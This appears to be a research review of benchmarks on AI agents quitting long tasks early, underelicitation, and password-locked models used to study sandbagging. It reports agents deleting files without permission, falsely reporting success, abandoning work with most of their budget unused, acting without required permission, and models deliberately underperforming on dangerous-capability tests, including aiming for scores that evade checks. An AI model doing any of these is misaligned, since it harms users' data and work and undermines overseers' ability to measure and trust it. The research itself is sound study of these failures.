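In July, Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that recent advanced models show far higher rates of misalignment than earlier ones. Developers were also complaining that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted files without permission. The investor Matt Shumer said an agent had erased almost everything on his Mac. Greenblatt suspects that such overreach may have a similar cause to false reports of success, though deleting too much is a different problem from stopping early.

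None of this directly tests his forecasts. A direct test would give newer models long jobs near the limit of their ability and compare what they report finishing with what they actually finished.

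## Agents that stop long tasks with budget left

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models long jobs and measured how much of each job they finished. It also recorded how much of its budget a model had left when it stopped. The benchmark does not score what the models claimed to have done, so it cannot test Greenblatt's forecasts about false reports.

### How the tasks get longer

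The tasks take place in seven simulated businesses, including finance, logistics, manufacturing and document publishing. Each business has a set of skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as reviewing a document. A generator applies these procedures to particular pages, bookings or invoices, and links the pieces of work so that some depend on others. It lengthens a task by adding more pieces. A new page may build on the page before it, combine several earlier pages, or reuse a result from much further back. In some tasks, a change partway through makes finished work out of date. The shortest document tasks have 6 to 10 pages and the longest have 52 to 105.

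A rule-based program first completes every task using the same tools as the models, which proves that the task is possible. A task's length is the number of tokens in the program's tool calls and their results. There are five length bands with 210 tasks each. The upper limit is about 65,000 tokens in the shortest band and about a million in the longest.

The program's run also determines how many tool attempts a model may make: the program's total number of calls plus half the number of business operations among them. If the program made 1,200 calls, of which 1,000 were business operations and the rest were queries, the model gets 1,700 attempts. Failed attempts count toward this limit. The allowance is usually enough, since successful runs typically took 8% to 12% more attempts than the program.

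### Stopping with most of the allowance left

| Model | Tasks passed, shortest band | Tasks passed, longest band | Goals met, shortest band | Goals met, longest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 52.4% | 95.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 22.9% | 94.3% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 26.2% | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 8.1% | 92.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 1.9% | 80.9% | 34.1% |

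The pass rate of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell the most, from 78.6% on the shortest tasks to 8.1% on the longest. Pass rates can fall on longer tasks even if a model tries just as hard, because it passes a task only if everything in it is right. A model that gets each page right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get all of a hundred pages right only 37% of the time.

Such a model would still get about 99% of the pages right, whereas the share of goals that Gemini met fell to 21.3%. That drop could happen without a loss of effort, since one early mistake can block all the work that depends on it. The unused allowance is better evidence of lost effort. Of 2,826 failed runs, only 169 ended because the allowance ran out, while in 2,558 the model submitted a final answer. In some of these failed submissions, the model had met less than a quarter of its goals and had more than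 half of its allowance left. Such cases made up 2.4% of failed submissions on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the longest. For Gemini, they made up 83.0% on the longest tasks, where its failed submissions left a median of 96.1% of the allowance unused.

In one document task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after finishing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 allowed tool attempts. After an automatic prompt to confirm its answer, with instructions for continuing, it submitted again without doing any more work. At about 16 attempts per page, all 81 pages would have taken around 1,270 attempts, well within the limit unless the later pages were harder.

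Greenblatt suspected that models learn to stop before they run out of context. In SkillHorizon, the harness replaces older parts of a session with a summary once the session reaches an estimated 200,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped before that point, so a bad summary cannot explain why it stopped, but a learned habit of avoiding long sessions could.

The instructions allowed a model to end the task "whether complete or incomplete" as long as it stated accurately what was unfinished. Stopping early was therefore not dishonest in itself, and some models may have taken this as permission to do so. But Grok 4.6 had the same instructions and completed every page in all 30 of the longest document tasks. The models also ran at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have led some of them to continue.

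### The same tasks in a different harness

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on 50 of the finance tasks. Its success rate rose from 18% to 84%, and failed final answers fell from 38 to 8. The tasks, the allowances and the reasoning setting were the same, so the 18% result was a clear case of underelicitation.

However, switching to Codex changed three things at once. The model called the business operations directly, whereas in the main harness it had to write each action as structured text and use an interface organised around the skills. Requests also reached the model by a different route, and Codex shortens long sessions differently. Any of these could explain the improvement. A change of format can matter a great deal, as it did when Aider tested GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex or something similar, which would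 make that harness more familiar to the model. Separating the effects of the three changes would require testing all eight combinations, or 400 runs on these 50 tasks.

The improvement is weaker evidence about early stopping than it seems. In the main evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol met 86% to 94% of the goals in finance tasks of every length, but passed only one of the 90 tasks in the three longest bands. It typically failed those by nearly finishing the job but leaving some errors or gaps, which is very different from completing only 11 of 81 pages. Easier tools could help the model fix the last errors without making it more likely to continue a job it would otherwise abandon. The obvious next test is to run the longest document tasks in Codex.

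Until someone does that, it is safer to describe early stopping as something a model does in a particular harness. The same weights gave very different results in two harnesses, so a benchmark that uses only one cannot show that a model generally stops early. But the harness does not fully explain early stopping, because Grok kept working in the harness where GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini stopped.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the weakness lies in the models rather than the harnesses. The study ran eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks and found the same kinds of failure in all eight, such as not checking a result against the evidence. But six of the combinations used Claude Code, and the other two harnesses each ran one model that appeared nowhere else. Because no model was tested in two harnesses, the study can't separate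 the effect of the model from that of the harness. It does show that the failures are not limited to one product.

Researchers already knew that the software around a model could make a large difference to its performance. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gains as better tools, prompting and similar improvements. Most of the improvements they reviewed were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. The estimates came from published results for the models of the time, so the numbers don't carry over to GPT-5.6 Sol.

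### Low effort or poor judgment of what remains

An agent may stop because it has learned not to continue, or because it wrongly believes it has finished. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, found apparent examples of both. They gave 17 models 46 long jobs, such as repairing a data pipeline or reproducing an experiment, with a limit of 90 minutes. A program scored each part of the job to give an overall score between 0 and 1, and 0.95 or higher counted as a pass.

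In 79% of the failed runs, the agent was still working when time ran out. In another 19% (124 runs), it stopped by itself. These shares are approximate because they are based on 660 failed runs, while the paper's other totals imply 732. Early stopping was much less common than in SkillHorizon, but the time limit hides some of it, because an agent that would have given up after two hours is counted as having run out of time.

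The agents that stopped by themselves did so at very different scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.11 when it stopped, while the later Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51. In 14 runs, which Li and colleagues call false finishes, the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75. Seven models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They probably all missed a requirement that was hard to notice, since the agents could not see most of the checks. Low effort more plausibly explains why a model would stop at 0.11, although it may also have been stuck.

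A tester could distinguish these cases by pausing the agent when it tries to stop, asking it what is left to do, then giving it a list of the missing items and letting it continue.

| Answer when asked what is left | Result after receiving the list | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Names the missing items | Completes them | Low effort |
| Claims that nothing is left | Completes them | Poor judgment of what remains |
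| Either | Tries and fails | Lack of ability, at least in that harness |

The second row has a weakness, because an agent may claim that nothing is left in order to hide a gap it knows about. The agent's earlier reasoning or notes might show whether it had noticed the gap.

By this reasoning, the 81-page run looks more like low effort than poor judgment. The task brief listed the requested pages, the model could reread it at any time, and 70 pages is a lot to overlook. But the automatic message didn't mention the missing pages, and the model may have believed something was blocking it. SkillHorizon's models did not usually give up at the first obstacle. On the longest tasks, they returned to about 90% of the goals that had failed a check.

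Sometimes an agent stops because it doesn't know what to do next. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases built from the records of real patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. The agent has to work out which insurers, clinics and suppliers to contact, and it may take up to 150 actions. Across 14 models, agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those runs, the agent broke a rule on the way, most often by acting without permission it needed.

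When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a route known to work, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. They conclude that these models fail mainly because they don't find the route, and that they can follow it once they have it.

That rules out an inability to carry out the steps, but not low effort. An agent can fail to find a route because it searches badly or because it stops searching, and supplying the route solves both problems. The lower starting rate, 29.8%, is Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate in the main results, where it used an average of only 46 of its 150 actions. Perhaps it would have found more routes if it had kept looking.

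But unused actions alone are not good evidence of low effort. Claude Opus 5 averaged 71 actions and reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, while a model called Inkling averaged 127 and reached them all in 7.8%. To see whether Gemini stopped too soon, a tester could tell it that the case was unfinished, without revealing how to finish it, and let it use the remaining actions.

### Coding agents that keep working after the fix

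Agents that repair software often keep working after the job is done, rather than stopping early. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step an agent took. After the run, they tested each version with the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw, to find when it had first produced a correct fix.

If the first correct patch appears at step *F* and the agent stops at step *S*, the share of the run that comes afterwards is

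(S − F) / S

The main experiments used two open-weight models, and the median share in runs that ended successfully was between 35% and 60%. It was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. On one set of tasks, Qwen3-Coder typically had a correct patch by step 30 and stopped at step 48.

Most of this extra work had a purpose. The agents spent 48% to 63% of the extra steps on checks such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% on reading files and searching the code. They rarely changed the program again, except for one model on a harder set of tasks. An agent that can't see the official tests can't be sure its patch is correct, so it has good reason to check.

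Stopping too soon would have caused many more failures than continuing did. Among runs that produced a correct patch at some point, the first edit was already correct in 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. An agent that always stopped after its first edit would have failed in the other 18% to 62%. By continuing, agents broke a correct patch and left it broken in only 1% to 8% of cases. Cim and colleagues estimate how many steps an agent could save by stopping at the right moment, but an agent could save that many only if it knew the test results in advance. A practical rule would have to stop the agent later, for example after several different checks had passed.

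### A reward that could produce both patterns

*Termination Lag* and *SkillHorizon* have no models in common, so the two patterns may reflect differences between models, though a single reward could produce both.

Suppose an agent earns one point if a grader accepts the whole job and loses 0.0002 points for each tool call. It has just written a patch for a bug, and the patch has an 80% chance of being correct. If the agent can raise that chance to 90% by spending 20 more calls on checking, it would gain 0.10 points on average and lose 0.004, so training would reward it for checking.

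Now suppose the agent has finished 11 of 81 pages. The rest will take 1,500 more calls, and there is a 10% chance that every page will be right. Continuing also gains an average of 0.10 points, but the penalty for the extra calls is 0.30, so training would reward the agent for stopping. If every attempt at the long job fails, GRPO can again turn even a tiny penalty into strong pressure to stop sooner.

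Without any penalty, the reward would not favour stopping. But it would do little to encourage persistence either, because an agent that rarely finishes the whole job is rarely rewarded for continuing.

If each finished page earned credit, an agent that expected to get half of the 70 remaining pages right would do better to continue. Those pages would be worth 0.86 points in total, so it would gain 0.43 by continuing, more than the 0.30 it would lose. SkillHorizon already has a program that checks each goal separately, so developers could use tasks of this kind for training. If a grader read only the closing report, credit for each page would reward the agent for claiming to have finished pages, whether or not it had.

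The length of the training tasks could also explain why agents stop early. In the main coding experiments, a typical successful run lasted between 48 and 108 steps. If most of a model's training tasks were about that long, it might learn to stop after a similar amount of work on any task, even if a small bug needs less and 81 pages need far more.

SkillHorizon's results fit this only partly. In six of the seven businesses, the models met more goals on the longest tasks than on the shortest, so they did not stop after a fixed amount of work. But in logistics, Gemini completed 96.7% of the 16 bookings in the shortest tasks and only 0.4% of the 224 to 320 bookings in the longest, or about one. The longer tasks also had eight route legs instead of four, so each booking may have taken more work, but probably not fifteen times as much. A habit of working for a familiar length of time would have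 produced more than one booking. Gemini's result fits the first explanation better, that a model learns to give up on jobs it has little chance of completing.

These explanations are guesses, because the benchmarks measure only the behavior of finished models. A more direct test would be to give the same model, in the same harness, one bug to fix in some runs and 50 similar bugs in others. If it rechecked the single fix many times but abandoned the longer list after ten bugs, one model would have shown both patterns. Developers could then retrain copies of the model, some with credit for each bug fixed and some without, and see which copies finish the list.

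## Puzzle experiments on whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt and colleagues used a set of building puzzles to test whether models try less hard on bigger tasks. Their measure of goal-directedness compares a model's score on a whole task with the score predicted from its performance on the parts.

### Measuring blocks and stacking them

The tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It doesn't know their heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each reading has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height, and the model is told that repeated readings give a better estimate.

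In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers recorded its errors there, then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that makes similar errors and stacks the two blocks it takes to be tallest. The simulated towers give the predicted score, and towers of two randomly chosen blocks give a baseline. Goal-directedness is then

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the average height of the model's towers, R* is the predicted average and R₀ is the random one. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had misjudged its abilities.

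Suppose there are three blocks, 9, 8 and 7 centimetres high. The possible towers are 17, 16 and 15 centimetres high, so random choice averages 16. A model that takes four readings of each block and stacks the two with the highest averages will pick the right pair about 97% of the time, and its towers will average 16.97 centimetres. With one reading of each block, it will pick the right pair about 80% of the time and average 16.78. If the model takes four readings when measuring is its only job, but only one when it has a tower to build, its goal-directedness is

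(16.78 − 16) / (16.97 − 16) ≈ 0.80

Its towers are only 2 millimetres shorter on average, but it achieved just four-fifths of the improvement over chance that it could have.

The method detects low effort only when a model tries harder on the small task than on the large one. Everitt and colleagues assume this is usually the case. In the example, if the model takes a single reading in both tests, the predicted average also drops to 16.78, and the model scores a perfect 1.

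They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | No model clearly used its abilities fully |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Several models used their abilities fully |
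| Plan and execute | Choose such a division and build it, despite distractions and random changes to some actions | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to full use |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | No model clearly used its abilities fully |

The models fell short at gathering information largely because they took too few readings. Every model measured each block fewer times when it also had to build a tower than when measuring was its only task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several readings of each, then went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best available.

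A model could also score low because it was very good at the separate parts. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers. The models ranked in a fairly similar order across all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model, though all the tests used blocks.

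Everitt and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Lack of ability can't explain the part of the shortfall that encouragement removed. But even with encouragement, the towers were far below the predicted height, so most of the shortfall needs another explanation.

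### Combining skills as a skill of its own

The remaining shortfall could mean that the model lacks the ability to combine the separate skills. A model may know how to measure blocks and stack them but not realize that accurate stacking requires repeated measurement. In that case it is doing its best, and the prediction is too high.

The researchers mainly reply that the models' transcripts nearly always contained the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before deciding how to stack them. But in the three tasks with two towers, some models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

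Long conversations can also lower performance, so the researchers had the Gemini models estimate each block's height in turn, then build the tower in the same conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause of their weaker performance there. But this result doesn't answer the objection about combining skills, because the researchers chose the steps and their order, which would also help a model that is bad at combining steps.

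Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark is better evidence, because the model had named the missing step and could take as many readings as it liked. However, this is only one transcript. A stronger test would keep the whole task but require at least five readings per block. If the towers then reached the predicted height, that would show the model had been able to combine the skills all along.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement. A low score would then reflect a compromise between the user's goal and a trained one. A length penalty in training would be expected to produce such a compromise, but the researchers did not examine how developers had trained the models.

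### What a model's activations can add

A score measures how good a model's choices were, but not what information the model had when it made them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In the experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had to move one step at a time through a maze to a goal square. The model could see the whole maze.

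The model's moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Such a move doesn't show whether the model misread the maze or read it correctly and went for the key anyway.

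Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that predict facts about the maze from the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as several of the model's planned moves. The model's actions broadly fitted that map. Its activations held more information about the overall layout before it reasoned, and more about the next move afterwards.

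This makes it possible to judge a move against the maze as the model represents it. A model might move left when the goal is on the right. If the map in its activations puts the goal on the left, the move is a sensible attempt based on a wrong map. If the map is correct, the fault lies in its planning or its choice of move.

However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so a correct map doesn't prove that the model knowingly made a bad move. The study also left out information gathering, where Everitt and colleagues had found the clearest shortfall, because the model could see the whole maze. Arghal and colleagues chose to show the whole maze partly because even leading models do badly when they see only part of one, which makes it hard to tell low ability from a lack of goal-directedness. A probe for how uncertain a model is about a block's height would be more relevant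 to effort, because it could show whether the model stops measuring while its own estimate is still poor.

### Reasoning that gets shorter as puzzles get harder

Another sign of effort in reasoning models is the number of tokens they write before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) counted these tokens as they made four puzzles larger and therefore harder.

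The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

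The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model related to R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

On every puzzle, accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero. On Hanoi, it began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models used more reasoning tokens as difficulty rose, until about the point where accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point they used fewer, although they mostly had plenty of budget left. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. A flat length penalty can teach models to give up on hard problems in a similar way, but Shojaee and colleagues had no access to the training of the commercial models.

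They also put the solution method in the prompt for Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for a version of Hanoi with shuffled disk labels. The prompt gave a rule for every move, but accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew. So finding the method cannot have been the only difficulty.

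### Output limits and puzzles without a solution

The quickest reply to the Apple study was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its strongest point is that the study marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people.

Lawsen also argued that long solutions do not fit within a model's output limit. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000 limit. But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600. Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggested that the models choose to stop. In one replication on social media, a model gave the first part of a solution and wrote that it would stop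 there to avoid making the answer too long.

If most failures were like that, the models would have been lazy rather than unable to solve the puzzle. But Shojaee and colleagues found that in the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Saving space doesn't explain why a model would break the rules at that point.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials to be sure of the result. The programs show that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves without an error. With a 1% chance of error on each move, a model would complete all 255 moves of the 8-disk puzzle only about 8% of the time.

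Shojaee and colleagues have since removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They reply that the models they tested mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs on, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 with no randomness in its choice of tokens, and its accuracy on Hanoi collapsed slightly earlier than before. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model that always picks the most likely token can still make an occasional error.

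### Whether the fall in tokens survives

Two later studies tested Hanoi in ways that kept the required output short. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. The number of tokens per request rose with difficulty while the model could solve the puzzle, then fell once it could not.

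*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often repeated moves in loops. When they wrote the whole solution at once, their performance collapsed without their reaching the 30,000-token limit. The study ran each test only once.

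So the criticism doesn't explain the fall in tokens on Hanoi, which begins at sizes where a solution exists and fits easily within the limit, and appears again when the model has to write only a few moves. It does invalidate the evidence from the largest River Crossing puzzles, since they have no solution and a model is right to stop working on them.

The fall doesn't always happen, though. Among the River Crossing puzzles that can be solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most tokens on those it failed most often, which had four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs without much extra reasoning. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model work on Hanoi together, the copies kept writing at length even when they failed, moving disks back and forth.

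A fall in tokens also does not show that the models could have done better. Shojaee and colleagues gave models with and without reasoning the same total token budget to spend on repeated attempts. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds failed at every budget. If more tokens would not have helped, stopping early saved tokens without hurting the results, and there was no underelicitation. But many separate attempts are not the same as one longer attempt. A better test would be to make the model continue in the runs where it stopped early and check whether it ever solves the puzzle.

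The models also may not have stopped trying. The prompt told them to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution, but Lawsen notes that on large puzzles they tended to go straight to the final list instead. Reasoning tokens may therefore have fallen partly because the models moved the work from their reasoning into their answers.

### Newer models on hard puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. It still reports a sharp collapse in performance on Hanoi once the solution is longer than a model can keep track of.

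Models have improved quickly on other puzzles. In the tests in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the 200 puzzles in each benchmark in April. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 puzzles of each of three kinds:

| Puzzle | Solved | Average tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, hard version | 100% | 3,797 |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 54% | 50,794 |
| Maze-Hard | 26% | 14,319 |

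Of the model's 23 failures on Sudoku, 14 came from reaching the output limit. Lawsen's complaint about limits therefore applies much better here than to eight-disk Hanoi, and the 54% success rate is a lower bound on what the model can do. On the mazes, the model failed more often and wrote far less. It may have given up, but mazes and Sudokus need different kinds of work, so their token counts are not directly comparable. Testing for the pattern that Shojaee and colleagues found would require varying the size of one puzzle.

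### Dropping a line of reasoning too early

A reasoning model can write a great deal and still give each idea too little attention, dropping a promising approach early and moving on to another. In 2025 researchers began to call this "underthinking".

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that newer models changed strategy more often per thousand tokens as mathematical problems became harder. Some also wrote less in total. In failed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest problems and 73,900 on the hardest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 31,300 and 19,900. But Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more on the hardest problems than on the easiest. The paper's simplest explanation is that models give up on individual approaches more quickly when a problem is hard.

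A model may also switch approaches often because the problem is hard and more approaches fail. To show that the model was underthinking, a tester would have to return it to an approach it had dropped and find that the approach leads to the answer.

In other studies, however, models tended to write more when they struggled. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from 25 models and found that the wrong ones were 23% longer on average. GPT-5 used 86% more tokens when it was wrong. In *OckBench* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning models generally wrote more on harder problems. On problems they rarely solved, the amount they wrote varied widely and was often large. These results are compatible with the curve that Shojaee and colleagues found, because the models they tested also wrote the most at puzzle sizes where they already failed often. But the results make it unlikely that models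 usually give up early on hard problems.

### Wrong answers about pictures that models could describe

Even earlier, researchers used "laziness" for errors that models made without any reasoning. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LazyBench, a set of 101 images with four questions about each. One is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a man is wearing a beige cap, and another requires the model to describe the same thing.

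GPT-4o answered 60% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but 84% of its descriptions were correct. When it got a yes-or-no question wrong, it still described the relevant detail correctly three quarters of the time.

These numbers are too high as an estimate of how common this was, because Zhao and colleagues chose images on which GPT-4V, an earlier model, had failed. The correct answer to every yes-or-no question was also "no", so a model that tends to answer "yes" would do badly however well it sees. They left out one small model because it answered "yes" every time. A better estimate comes from 1,000 yes-or-no questions in an existing benchmark, which they had not selected this way. The open model LLaVA-1.5-13B got 192 wrong, and it could describe the relevant detail correctly in 79 of those cases.

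These errors are underelicitation, because the model's answer to another question showed what it could see. They are not laziness in the sense of doing less than the user asked, since the user had asked for one word. A likely cause is that a one-word answer leaves no room for reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a description first, GPT-4o's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose from 60% to 71%. This fixed only 37.5% of the cases they had counted as lazy, so the lack of room was probably not the only cause. A tendency to answer "yes" could account for some of the rest. Reversing the questions so that "yes" was correct would have shown how much.

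## Models trained to hide a skill, and how far retraining recovers it

When a model answers badly, testers usually don't know how well it could have answered. Everitt and colleagues had to estimate that from the parts of each task, and their result is only as good as the estimate. Researchers can get around the problem by hiding a skill in a model themselves. They train the model to use the skill only when the prompt contains a password, and to perform badly otherwise. With the password, they can measure what this password-locked model is able to do. They then try to recover the skill without the password, as an outside tester would have to, and score each method by the share of the gap it closes:

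share recovered = (E − L) / (P − L)

L is the model's score without the password, P is its score with the password, and E is its score after the attempt. If a model scores 25% without the password, 75% with it and 65% after further training, the training recovered 80% of the gap. The formula has the same form as the measure of goal-directedness, but its ceiling, P, is measured rather than estimated.

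Researchers train models to hide a skill to prepare for sandbagging, which *AI Sandbagging* (Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) defines as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". In that paper, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities when told to, while keeping up their scores on harmless tests. Models could also aim for a particular score, which would let them escape the check for scores below chance.

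These models underperformed because researchers had told or trained them to. A password-locked model also has no strategy, and is only a stand-in for a model that would underperform because of the consequences of doing well.

### One correct answer was often enough

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid four skills in models with about seven billion weights by training them to imitate a weaker model unless given a password. The researchers then trained the models further on correct answers, called demonstrations, without the password.

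| Hidden skill | Demonstrations needed | How far the skill returned |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Solving mathematics problems | Often one | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | A few | Well short of the score with the password |
| Answering multiple-choice questions | A few hundred | Close to the score with the password |

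When a model improves after further training, the training may have taught it the skill instead of revealing it. Training that contains less information can account for less of the improvement. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so if its score on hundreds of other problems jumps after a single demonstration, most of the ability must have been there already.

Multiple-choice questions probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise. The problem with the explanations of faulty code was probably that the model could not imitate the demonstrations well. Training on answers from the unlocked version of the same model instead restored every skill almost completely.

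The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised them above Llama's level but often left them far below their own full ability, no matter how many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills partly by training it on answers from an earlier Claude. Their results suggest that such a test could understate what the newer model can do.

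Training on one area of mathematics also restored the others, and in a model that hid both coding and mathematics, demonstrations of one helped restore the other. On the multiple-choice questions, how far recovery spread varied by subject. It spread even when each subject had its own password, although those models hid their skills less well before retraining. Demonstrations from a subject in which the model was not hiding any skill did little to restore hidden skills in other subjects. A tester who trains a model only on tasks where it hides nothing may therefore learn nothing about its ability on other tasks.

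### Training on scores alone

Sometimes nobody can write a correct answer, but a program or a person can recognise one. Greenblatt and colleagues tested reinforcement learning for this case, giving the model one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. This restored most of the hidden ability to write code and explain faults, but only if the locked model still gave enough correct answers for the training to build on.

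One of their methods shows why. In each round, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, choosing at random among ties. If the locked model gets one problem in ten right, it produces about 64 correct answers, and nearly everything it trains on is correct. If it gets one in a thousand right, most rounds produce at most one correct answer, and the rest of the 64 are wrong answers picked at random.

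In mathematics, the locked models imitated a very weak model that rarely solved anything, and reinforcement learning recovered much less of the hidden skill. Models that produced only random tokens did not recover at all. Training first on some mediocre demonstrations often helped, because it gave the model its first few successes.

The same condition applies to laziness. Even in the format where it did worse, GPT-4 Turbo passed enough of Aider's refactoring tasks for reinforcement learning to reward its successes. GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 4 of SkillHorizon's 210 longest tasks, so a developer would have to reward it for finishing parts of tasks instead.

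### Hiding that resists retraining

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on models with a stronger form of hiding called circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking adds training that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in the earlier study, prompting and further training could both recover hidden skills on multiple-choice questions. When the hidden skill was writing code, only further training worked. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs, failed.

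Le and colleagues repeated part of this comparison on eleven password-locked models of different sizes. Further training recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap. On a circuit-broken model that they built, further training recovered at most 19%. That model still had the skill, since it did almost as well as the original when given the password.

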